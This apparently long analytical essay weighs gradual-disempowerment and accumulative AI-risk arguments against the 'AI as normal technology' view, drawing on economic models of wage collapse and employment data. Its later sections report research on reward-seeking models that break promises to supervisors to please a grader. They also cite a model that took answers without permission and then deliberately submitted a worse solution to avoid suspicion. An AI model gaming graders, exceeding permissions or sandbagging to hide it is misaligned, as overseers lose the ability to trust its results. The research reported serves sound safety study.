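The total is two failures if *b* is 0.5, five if it is 0.8, 10 if it is 0.9 and 20 if it is 0.95. Once *b* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and one failure could spread through the entire network. Resilience could therefore decline for years with little visible effect, and then a slight further decline could make an ordinary accident disastrous. The state of the network matters more than the size of the trigger. Ten initial failures when *b* is 0.5 do no more damage than one when *b* is 0.95.

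Real networks do fail like this. In August 2003, a software bug disabled the alarms at an Ohio power company, and its operators didn't notice that lines were touching overgrown trees and shutting down. The failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity, but most people had power again within a few days. The equation includes the number of failures but not how long they last, and an existential catastrophe requires failures that nobody can repair.

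### The "perfect storm"

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of the harms in it:

- **M**anipulation: AI assistants adapt propaganda to each person, and there is so much fake material that rational public debate becomes nearly impossible.
- **I**nsecurity: criminals take over household devices, even mirrors and refrigerators, and use them to attack power grids and communications. Small private laboratories use AI to design pathogens.
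- **S**urveillance and lost **t**rust: democracies as well as authoritarian states monitor their citizens, who start to censor themselves.
- **E**conomic destabilisation: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Companies resist the taxes that would pay for an adequate basic income.
- **R**ights infringement: AI systems profile people unfairly and make breaches of privacy routine.

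The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents, which leaves billions of people in the dark. Each earlier harm then makes recovery harder. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. Years of disinformation have divided people, so attempts to restore order meet with riots. AI errors that had seemed minor spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy at home to organise a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

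Kasirzadeh says that recovery from all this would be extremely hard and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility. The scenario therefore makes a global disaster believable without showing that it would be permanent. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere within weeks, but world output was growing again by 2021, so it gives little reason to think the damage would last.

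Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the world is this complicated, and proposes monitoring each sector for signs that it is close to a threshold, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the banking system as a whole. But nobody yet knows where the thresholds are, and Kasirzadeh leaves finding them to future simulations. Until someone runs those simulations, it is hard to judge Kasirzadeh's claim that the accumulative hypothesis is no less plausible than the decisive one. Jedlička, who makes the accumulative scenario one of his two main targets, considers such forecasts rather unlikely to come true.

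One can accept that harms from AI accumulate without concluding that they lead to catastrophe. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea of accumulation to everyday use of AI, where repeated exchanges may cause harm even though no single one breaks a rule. It treats these risks as separate from existential risks but deserving of the same sustained attention.

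### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, not that it is unimportant. They describe their predictions as a median forecast and give no probabilities.

They expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades, because researchers have to invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and people and businesses have to decide whether to use them. Each stage can only move so fast, so a breakthrough in the laboratory may do little to speed up the others. Thomas Edison, for example, opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but American factories saw large gains in productivity only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned them around many small motors instead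 of one big steam engine.

In the future that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, but people and organisations remain in charge, and controlling AI makes up a growing part of their work. They say they don't know what comes afterwards. They point out that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. Their forecast therefore doesn't rule out a loss of control after the period it covers.

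Even if AI adoption is slow on average, it can be fast in places that matter a great deal. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. A weakness in a power grid that many other services depend on could cause the kind of cascade Kasirzadeh describes, even while most offices are still deciding how to use AI.

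Narayanan and Kapoor expect serious harm even if AI is a normal technology. They think it would probably have the same drawbacks as earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. They recommend resilience as the main protection against catastrophe, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. For example, a rule that allowed only a few companies to build advanced AI might make an AI takeover less likely, but it would also give those companies a great deal of power.

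### What they say about Kasirzadeh

Later in the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say the shift of focus they recommend "roughly maps onto" Kasirzadeh's distinction, with less attention to AI takeover and more to the gradual erosion of institutions. They then explain where they disagree.

They object that Kasirzadeh's account still relies largely on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, whereas their own concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism". This objection applies more to Kasirzadeh's perfect storm scenario than to the hypothesis. In the scenario, hackers cause the blackout and private laboratories design pathogens, but the lost jobs, the concentration of wealth and the unstable markets need no attacker. The hypothesis requires only some triggering event, and a software fault like the one in Ohio would be enough.

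They also think such risks are unlikely to be existential, though still extremely serious. Companies pursuing profit could in principle weaken a society as badly as hackers could, so blaming capitalism doesn't lead to this conclusion. It fits better with their expectations that AI will spread slowly and people will stay in control, which would give people time to repair one kind of damage before the next arrives. That would keep *b* well below 1 in the equation above. Kasirzadeh's argument requires damage to build up faster than people can repair it, and neither side has measured the two rates.

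### Common ground with the *AI 2027* team

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) responded to readers who took "normal" to mean that little would change. They wrote that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and explained why it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, the scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years.

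Two months later, in November 2025, they and three of the scenario's authors published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. The essay grew out of a workshop that July, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then wrote the first draft. The group still disagreed "wildly" about the long term.

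Everyone in the group agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI, which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything top human workers can, equally well but faster and more cheaply. Before then, people who lose one task to AI can probably move to another, and industries hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust the systems. The group members who wrote *AI 2027* added that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat earlier, as it approached strong AGI.

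They also agreed that the world would not be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. The three *AI 2027* authors thought this more likely than not, and gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor thought no company could build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from real-world use, which would limit the pace of development. They said that if it did arrive within the decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

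This concession also matters for the slower arguments. Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines eventually outcompete people in almost every role, which is close to the definition of strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that life would stay normal in that case. They say their framework might still help if strong AGI arrived gradually, but they think that endpoint is too far away to foresee or plan for. So the two groups disagree less about what such AI would do to society than about whether anyone can usefully reason about it now.

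Both groups in Asterisk also agreed that current AI should not autonomously control critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions. But the *AI 2027* authors thought it might make sense to hand over important decisions later, once developers had rigorously shown that a system was aligned or adequately controlled. They expected most controls other than alignment to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected such controls to keep helping.

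The rule would prevent an obvious transfer of power, such as putting an AI system in sole charge of a missile force. It would do less to prevent an official from keeping formal authority while approving whatever the AI recommends. The essay also supports the spread of AI through the economy as long as nobody forces it, but gradual disempowerment could happen through such voluntary adoption.

### What moved in their position by November 2026

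In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They sort responses to AI by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organisations.

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "technological determinism" for taking AI's power seriously while ignoring the bottlenecks. They write that many heads of AI companies do this, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the growth of capabilities. Other people see the bottlenecks clearly but treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously, which is the "missing quadrant" of their title.

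Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. A determinist may predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic may reply that drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right about the delay but should then ask whether trials could safely become faster, for instance by testing some drugs in computer simulations.

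Much of this was already in the 2025 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had called electricity and the internet transformative and had recommended resilience, and they still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. But the emphasis has moved in two ways:

- In 2025 they stressed continuity with the past, and said that keeping control of AI required no drastic policy interventions. In 2026 they say that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". Controlling AI and adapting to it are different goals, so the statements are compatible, but the later one asks much more of governments.
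- The joint essay quotes them as saying that they didn't discuss AI improving itself much, because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. In 2026 the first question on their research agenda is how to measure progress towards it.

They accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they haven't adopted the *AI 2027* forecast. They see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can easily check success and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents produced.

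Their plan to ease bottlenecks is also in tension with Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because a bottleneck is often a person whose cooperation an organisation needs. A drug trial, for example, needs doctors, volunteers and inspectors, any of whom can refuse. Simulated trials could save many lives by bringing good drugs to patients sooner, but they would also remove some of those chances to refuse. A careful reform could speed up testing and still let inspectors block a drug, as long as the reformers knew which delays had been protecting people.

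### Where the two sides agree and part

Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, who both see structural risks as potentially existential, agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on several points:

- **Causes:** Serious harm can come from the ordinary behaviour of companies and governments, without a superintelligence that turns against people.
- **Resilience:** Making each AI system safe isn't enough, because society also has to withstand failures. Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk by the loss of resilience, and Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence.
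- **Institutional reform:** Existing institutions won't cope unless they change. Kasirzadeh wants oversight bodies in different sectors to share what they learn, and Kulveit and colleagues want faster democratic procedures.

The agreement on reform has limits. Kasirzadeh would add international controls on superintelligence, similar to those on nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably count such controls among the drastic measures they oppose. Resilience also helps less against gradual disempowerment, because a society could become very good at surviving shocks while depending less and less on its people.

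They disagree more sharply about how bad the outcome would be, whether it would last and how much work would remain for people:

| | Kasirzadeh | Kulveit and colleagues | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Civilisation could collapse | People could lose control of their future, and might die out | Harm could be extremely serious but is unlikely to be existential |
| Permanence | Society can't recover after the trigger | People lose the means to regain their influence | People and organisations stay in control for the foreseeable future |
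| Human work | Many jobs disappear, but AI need not replace everyone | Machines outcompete people in almost every role | People still have plenty to do, including controlling AI |

The accumulating-harm arguments differ most from the view of AI as a normal technology over whether society would recover. Proponents of each could agree about every blackout, lost job and rigged election of the next ten years and still disagree about this. Evidence that people remained essential to most work would weaken Kulveit and colleagues' argument much more than Kasirzadeh's. People would keep much of the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose, but a fully employed society could still have fragile power grids, unstable markets and citizens who no longer trust one another.

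## Whether the argument needs AI that can replace almost all human labour

The case for gradual disempowerment depends on institutions no longer needing people. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how fast that might happen but are more definite about the endpoint. In the chart illustrating their economic argument, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero within a fixed time. They also describe a future in which workers' share of national income gradually falls towards zero.

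They draw on the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) to explain why displaced workers might have no other jobs to move to. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate and why. AI can increasingly do both the arithmetic and that thinking. Korinek and Stiglitz call it "worker-replacing technological change" if machines eventually do the full range of human thinking work.

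Gradual disempowerment depends on a strong claim about AI capability, even though it involves no sudden jump. The machines don't have to outwit humanity, as they do in the older argument, but they must be good at almost everything and cheap enough for employers to prefer them to ordinary workers. The older argument doesn't require such broad ability, because a system in a laboratory might seize power through exceptional skill at planning and hacking while being useless at nursing or plumbing.

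Kulveit and colleagues could rely instead on their weaker claim that the less institutions depend on people, the less influence people have. But people's influence may not fall steadily as they do fewer tasks, and in some economic models it rises for a long time before it falls.

### The last few tasks

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and its output needs every task, so doing more of one can't make up for the lack of another. Machines are free and can do everything except a share *s* of the tasks, which all 100 workers now do. The workers would produce 100 units a year without machines, and produce 100 ÷ *s* with them. Since the machines cost nothing, the workers receive all the output, and each earns 1 ÷ *s* units.

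When people still do 10% of the tasks, output is 1,000 and the wage is 10. When they do only 1%, output is 10,000 and the wage is 100. Once machines can do the last 1% too, the wage falls from 100 to zero, because no employer will pay a worker more than a machine costs, which is nothing.

Until technology could do every task, workers received all of the economy's income, and a strike would have stopped all production. Anyone who judged workers' position by their wages or share of income would have thought it was improving every year. Technology that can do 99% of tasks might differ only slightly from technology that can do them all, but workers' income and their power to stop production depend almost entirely on that difference.

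The example also assumes that every worker can do the tasks that remain. If only 10 of the 100 can do the last 1%, output is 10 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000, and those ten earn 100 each, while the other 90 have to compete with free machines.

### How wages could collapse earlier

Machines aren't free in practice, which makes workers' position less secure. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model an economy that has to build its machines out of savings. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine would need. They assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle rises at a steady rate, regardless of what happens in the economy. Tasks depend on one another, as in the illustration, but less strictly.

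Let *K* be the amount of machinery, *L* the number of workers and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. One unit of machinery does as much of an automated task as one worker. Wages stay above what a machine earns only as long as

*K* ÷ *L* > Φ ÷ (1 − Φ)

With ten units of machinery per worker, this stops being true when Φ reaches 10/11, or about 91%. By then, so few tasks require people that some workers have to take jobs machines can also do, which pulls everyone's wage down to a machine's earnings. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with this much machinery, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do about 91%, even though machines still can't do the other 9%.

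They simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out after five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink very quickly at first, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

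The figures of five and 20 years come from a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton of when AGI might arrive. They are inputs to the model, so the simulations are not evidence for those dates.

If no tasks are left for people, wages collapse however much the economy saves. If some tasks always remain, wages depend on whether automation outpaces the building of new machines, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages fall to what a machine earns and labour's share of income tends to zero if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by more than 18% a year. If it shrinks more slowly, wages keep growing.

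The pace of AI progress matters a great deal unless automation is complete. Defenders of gradual disempowerment who drop the claim that AI will do nearly everything may have to assume rapid progress instead, which these arguments were supposed to avoid.

Scarce resources could cause wages to fall even if AI can't replace almost all human labour. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and give it a 10% weight in production, wages in their model peak after about ten years even under business as usual. After 25 years they have fallen to a machine's earnings, although there are still tasks that only people can do.

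Society could also choose to keep some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of them, wages could keep growing even if machines could do everything.

### Being paid without being needed

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers what happens to wages once AI can do all work. The argument assumes that AI can do any kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

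Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it doesn't. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while live performances are probably supplementary, since people would miss them but growth could continue without more of them. In the model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work stays entirely human. Nobody can earn more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Because that limit is fixed while the economy keeps growing, labour's share of income tends to zero.

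Replacing almost all human labour could take far more computing power than the world has. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers could together perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, the computers would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and total computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match 8 billion. If replacing a worker took as much computing power as a brain uses, labour's share of income could still be as high as a half after that growth, and another hundredfold increase would reduce it to about 1%. But an AI system may need far less computing power than a brain to do a particular job, in which case labour's share would fall sooner.

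Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would together earn 1% of the old total wage. If that were more than they earn in the AI economy, a competitive market would already have moved them.

This is consistent with Korinek and Suh's result, which uses a different starting point. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computing power at all. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages also end up no lower than they would be without any automation, but far below their peak. *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), similarly argues that workers who start from today's partly automated economy might well lose. Restrepo's reasoning is also weaker if land or another resource is scarce, because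 the zone without AI would have to compete for it.

Even if Restrepo is right, good pay would not restore people's bargaining power. The economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but in Restrepo's AI economy "we would not be missed". This loss of bargaining power is very close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, and it can happen while total wages are higher than they were before AI.

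### What the critics of full automation dispute

Thompson and colleagues think Restrepo assumes more than the conclusion requires. They doubt that a machine could replace an athlete, since spectators care about human effort and achievement. But an economy can grow without human labour if machines can do enough of the tasks growth depends on. People could then keep working in sport, and perhaps in many other occupations, without becoming any more necessary.

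They are less sure that the necessary computing power will arrive. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Better algorithms have made up for much of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. Cost is another obstacle. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do. It estimates that employing people for these tasks will remain cost-effective for decades, even if automation gets 50% cheaper every year.

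Another reply challenges Restrepo's first premise. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), at least one essential physical task stays beyond machines, while computers do all the cognitive work. Output follows the formula

*Y* = *A* × *C*^(1−β) × *P*^β

where *C* is cognitive work, *P* is physical work and *A* is productivity. Labour's share then settles at β. If β is 0.3, workers receive 30% of all income forever, however many computers there are.

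That result depends on the Cobb–Douglas formula, in which each kind of work always receives the same share of income. In the illustration with 100 workers, where no task can substitute for another, people would receive all the income. A last human task is worth less the easier it is to make up for its absence by doing more of the other tasks. Nobody can yet observe how easy that would be in an economy where machines do almost everything.

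### The forecast that people will keep many jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor expect full automation to be a long way off. In their joint essay in Asterisk, they forecast that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs until at least 2075. They agree with *AI 2027* that AI will soon match experts on most existing tests, but they don't think such tests show that an occupation will be easy to automate.

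They do expect AI to be able to do most cognitive tasks in the long run. They point out that machines already do far more physical work than people, and that people moved on to other things. This time, they expect much of the new work to be controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them. Strong AGI would break this pattern because it would also be better than people at moving to new tasks.

Narayanan uses radiology as an example in slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but projections show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at any particular skill, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks.

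Radiology is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it is only one profession, and a prediction that gets the date wrong can still be right about the endpoint. The 50-year forecast is also only partly reassuring, because "many jobs" could mean half of all jobs or a tenth of them. Korinek and Suh's model allows wages to collapse while people are still better than machines at some tasks. Kulveit and colleagues set no date, so if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the world would have at least 50 years to prepare but might still reach the same endpoint.

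### How much influence people would lose if AI replaced only some of them

If AI replaces only some human work, people's income and their relative influence can move in opposite directions. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that labour's share of income in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages, so more automation should raise pay. They attribute 16% of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. Their proof assumes a competitive economy in which doubling all inputs doubles output.

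For example, suppose the economy doubles from 100 to 200 while labour's share falls from 60% to 40%. Workers' income rises by a third, from 60 to 80. But companies that once earned 60% of their revenue from people spending their wages might now earn only 40% that way, and would have more reason to please other customers. Workers would lose real influence, though they would be far from disempowered.

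Averages like these leave out which jobs people keep. Restrepo lists decision-making, policing and national security as possible bottlenecks, and machines would eventually be able to do this work. He lists hospitality and the arts as possible supplementary work. A country could automate its army and police and still have full employment, with people working in hotels, theatres and restaurants. Its government would have little to fear from a strike, even though AI had replaced only a minority of workers. The political part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument may therefore need AI to replace people only in the jobs that make a government depend on them, which is much less than almost all labour.

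But if the last human jobs consist of controlling AI systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the people who hold them will be very hard to replace. Whether that protects everyone else depends on how many such people there are. Korinek and Suh find that when workers differ in skill, automation can leave a shrinking group of "superstars" with ever-higher wages while most people's labour loses much of its value. If a million officials, engineers and inspectors controlled the AI systems, they would have a great deal of power over everyone else, and most people might have lost control to this small minority even though humanity hadn't lost it to machines.

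### What the 2026 employment figures show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looked for signs of replacement in employment records from the US payroll company ADP. The study followed the same companies from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could affect.

They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier,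 the gap was 15%. It came mostly from companies hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they take education into account, some of it predates generative AI, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

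Genre and Parpais reported on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French companies in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI. The companies expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

Canadian evidence on whether AI is reducing employment is mixed. In November 2026, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI had caused a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. An earlier study from the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed jobs were to AI. But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations than in others. It dates the rise in unemployment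 risk in those occupations from 2019, so generative AI can't explain all of it.

These studies measure what companies have done with the AI available so far. According to the French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), research can't yet establish AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and companies still make only modest use of AI. Using such figures to predict whether people would have other work to move to if AI were far more capable is even harder. In the illustration, all 100 workers keep their jobs and their wages rise until machines can do the last task, so healthy employment now doesn't refute the premise that AI will eventually replace almost everyone. A shortage of junior jobs doesn't confirm the premise either, as long as experienced workers in the same occupations are doing well.

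The shortage could still be the start of the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which a lack of trained people pushes companies towards AI. Pay may be more informative than the number of jobs. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse because displaced workers crowd into the tasks that machines can't do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have so far found changes in employment but not in basic pay. It would be much stronger evidence that displaced workers were running out of other work if their arrival began to lower pay in occupations that AI can't do.

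## Whether the argument needs AI systems that seek influence

AI could replace almost all human workers and still do exactly what its users ask. Christiano's story about influence-seeking systems would fail in that case, because it ends with those systems turning on people. Critch says his account doesn't need AI that seeks power, and Kulveit and colleagues say the same of theirs.

### Which accounts work with obedient AI

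Christiano's story about measurable goals works if AI systems obey requests literally, as when a system asked to lower reported crime suppresses complaints, but it mostly fails if they pursue what people intend.

The production web scenario depends more on misalignment than on AI that seeks power. If every company did what its shareholders intended, the shareholders could at least try to agree to stop using up farmland and oxygen.

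The accumulating harms Kasirzadeh describes don't require AI systems that seek influence, since criminals can misuse obedient AI and software can fail by accident. Gradual disempowerment also seems possible with AI that does just what its users intend, because AI gives employers the lower costs they want and governments the obedient armies they want.

People might be no worse off if AI systems had different goals from theirs, because they could still own property and trade with those systems. Retired people already live on savings without working, and the law protects individuals who are far weaker than everyone else combined. For this to work, the law would have to restrain AI systems much more powerful than the people it protected, and people's investments would have to grow about as fast as the AI systems' own.

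### Goals, habits and group outcomes

Discussions of "power-seeking" AI often mix up three things:

- **A goal of gaining power:** The system would look for new ways to gain power if its old ones stopped working.
- **A habit that spreads because it gains power:** Suppose some AI assistants always ask for access to more files. They get more done, so companies make more copies of them, even if no assistant has access as a goal.
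- **A group outcome that nobody sought:** If every driver's navigation app recommends the same side street, the street jams.

The term "influence-seeking" describes how a system behaves, so it covers systems that have influence as a goal and systems that seek it out of habit. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano also applies the concern to reasoning spread across a whole economy of interacting agents, or to engineers who keep adjusting an automated company until it performs better. On that reading, a company could seek influence even if none of the AI systems inside it did.

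This brings Christiano closer to Critch, whose production web could count as an influence-seeking pattern. But the location of the pattern matters for prevention, because testing each AI system might reveal a hidden goal but could miss a pattern that appears only when the systems work together.

### Evidence that training can produce unintended goals

The best recent evidence on models' goals is about reward-seeking, not power-seeking. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

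This is hard to detect, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents, to give them false beliefs about what the grader rewarded and what the developers wanted. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed this. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

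They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions.

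Højmark and colleagues also tested whether the later version was just more responsive to the documents, using harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. The results changed much less between versions when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and European Union law.

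These results apply only to the kinds of task tested. They also don't show why a model seeks reward. It might want approval for its own sake, or use approval to avoid modification and gain influence later. Only the second motive would make it the kind of system Christiano fears. But the study supports one step in his argument, that a system with the wrong aim can earn the same scores as one with the right aim.

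Some models also hide what they are doing. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its Claude Mythos model obtained correct answers without permission. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### How a habit can spread without being a goal

Training can also spread behaviour that neither the developers nor the model aimed for. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the Price equation, which Hendrycks applied to competition between AI systems, also describes changes within a training run. Training makes answers more or less likely, much as a market leads to more or fewer copies of an AI system. A trait can spread without being rewarded directly. If high-scoring answers happen to ask for extra access, for instance, the model will ask for access more often.

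Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on multiple-choice sums. Each question came with an answer that someone else had supposedly suggested, and the model earned a reward only for correct answers. If the suggestions had been right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. This makes sense if the model found the sums hard, because a suggestion that is right half the time is better than guessing among four options.

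Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. A model trained only to write code can succeed with habits specific to coding. If it also has to write essays, book travel and solve equations, working out what the grader rewards may be one of the few habits that helps with all of them.

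*Physics of RL* finds the same tendency in a toy model, where reward-seeking can start out much rarer and still become dominant if the training is varied enough. Multiplying the variety of training by a roughly constant factor can offset each tenfold cut in reward-seeking's starting probability. If real training works like this, developers who make their models more versatile may also make them more reward-seeking.

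These studies measured reward-seeking and agreement with users, not the pursuit of power. A habit of gaining access or appearing trustworthy could spread in the same way, but only if it accompanied high scores.

### Whether aligned AI would warn people

Suppose everyone had a loyal, honest AI adviser, as capable as Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become. Before a country automated its army, its citizens could ask their advisers whether they would later regret it. The advisers could warn them, suggest safeguards and negotiate an agreement with other people's advisers.

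A serious objection to the claim that gradual disempowerment doesn't need misaligned AI is that capable, aligned AI advisers would warn people about the danger. Advisers that couldn't see it would be less capable than the argument assumes, and advisers that saw it and said nothing would be misaligned. On this view, people could lose their influence for good only if some AI was misaligned or if they ignored very good advice.

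One reply is that advice can be good for each person who follows it and still leave everyone worse off. Suppose each of 1,000 companies can gain $10 million a year by automating, but doing so causes $20 million of damage, spread evenly over all 1,000. Each company bears only $20,000 of the damage it causes, so an honest adviser would recommend automating. Once they have all automated, each gains $10 million and loses $20 million. A company that had refused would have done even worse, and competition might have put it out of business.

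But the adviser could also tell its client that a ban binding all 1,000 companies would leave each $10 million a year better off, and it could help draft the ban and check that others obeyed it. A defender of gradual disempowerment therefore has to explain why the companies would still fail to agree.

Some people might not want an agreement. A president who was tired of depending on voters could ask an equally loyal adviser how to stop depending on them. If the government had better AI than its citizens, aligned AI might speed up the citizens' loss of power. But the president would still be in charge, so this would be a tyranny of some people over others. The citizens' loss of power could be just as permanent, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control to machines.

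Good advice might also come too late, because predicting how automation will affect politics is the kind of open-ended task on which Kapoor and colleagues see AI lagging. Companies might replace most of their accountants with AI years before AI could make such predictions reliably. And AI advisers trained on people's approval might tell users what they like to hear. That would be a form of misalignment, but it wouldn't require any AI to seek power.

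The objection is therefore strong if everyone has loyal advisers of similar ability before the important decisions are made. Kulveit and colleagues' argument still does not require AI that conspires or seeks power. But if they also assume that AI is well aligned and widely available, they need a much better explanation of why people would never recover their influence.

### What happens when each agent serves its own user

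AI agents that represent different people already have trouble coordinating. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents that each served one user with a single agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, and the score was the value of the completed work as a fraction of the best possible result.

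| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that couldn't | 7% | 2% |

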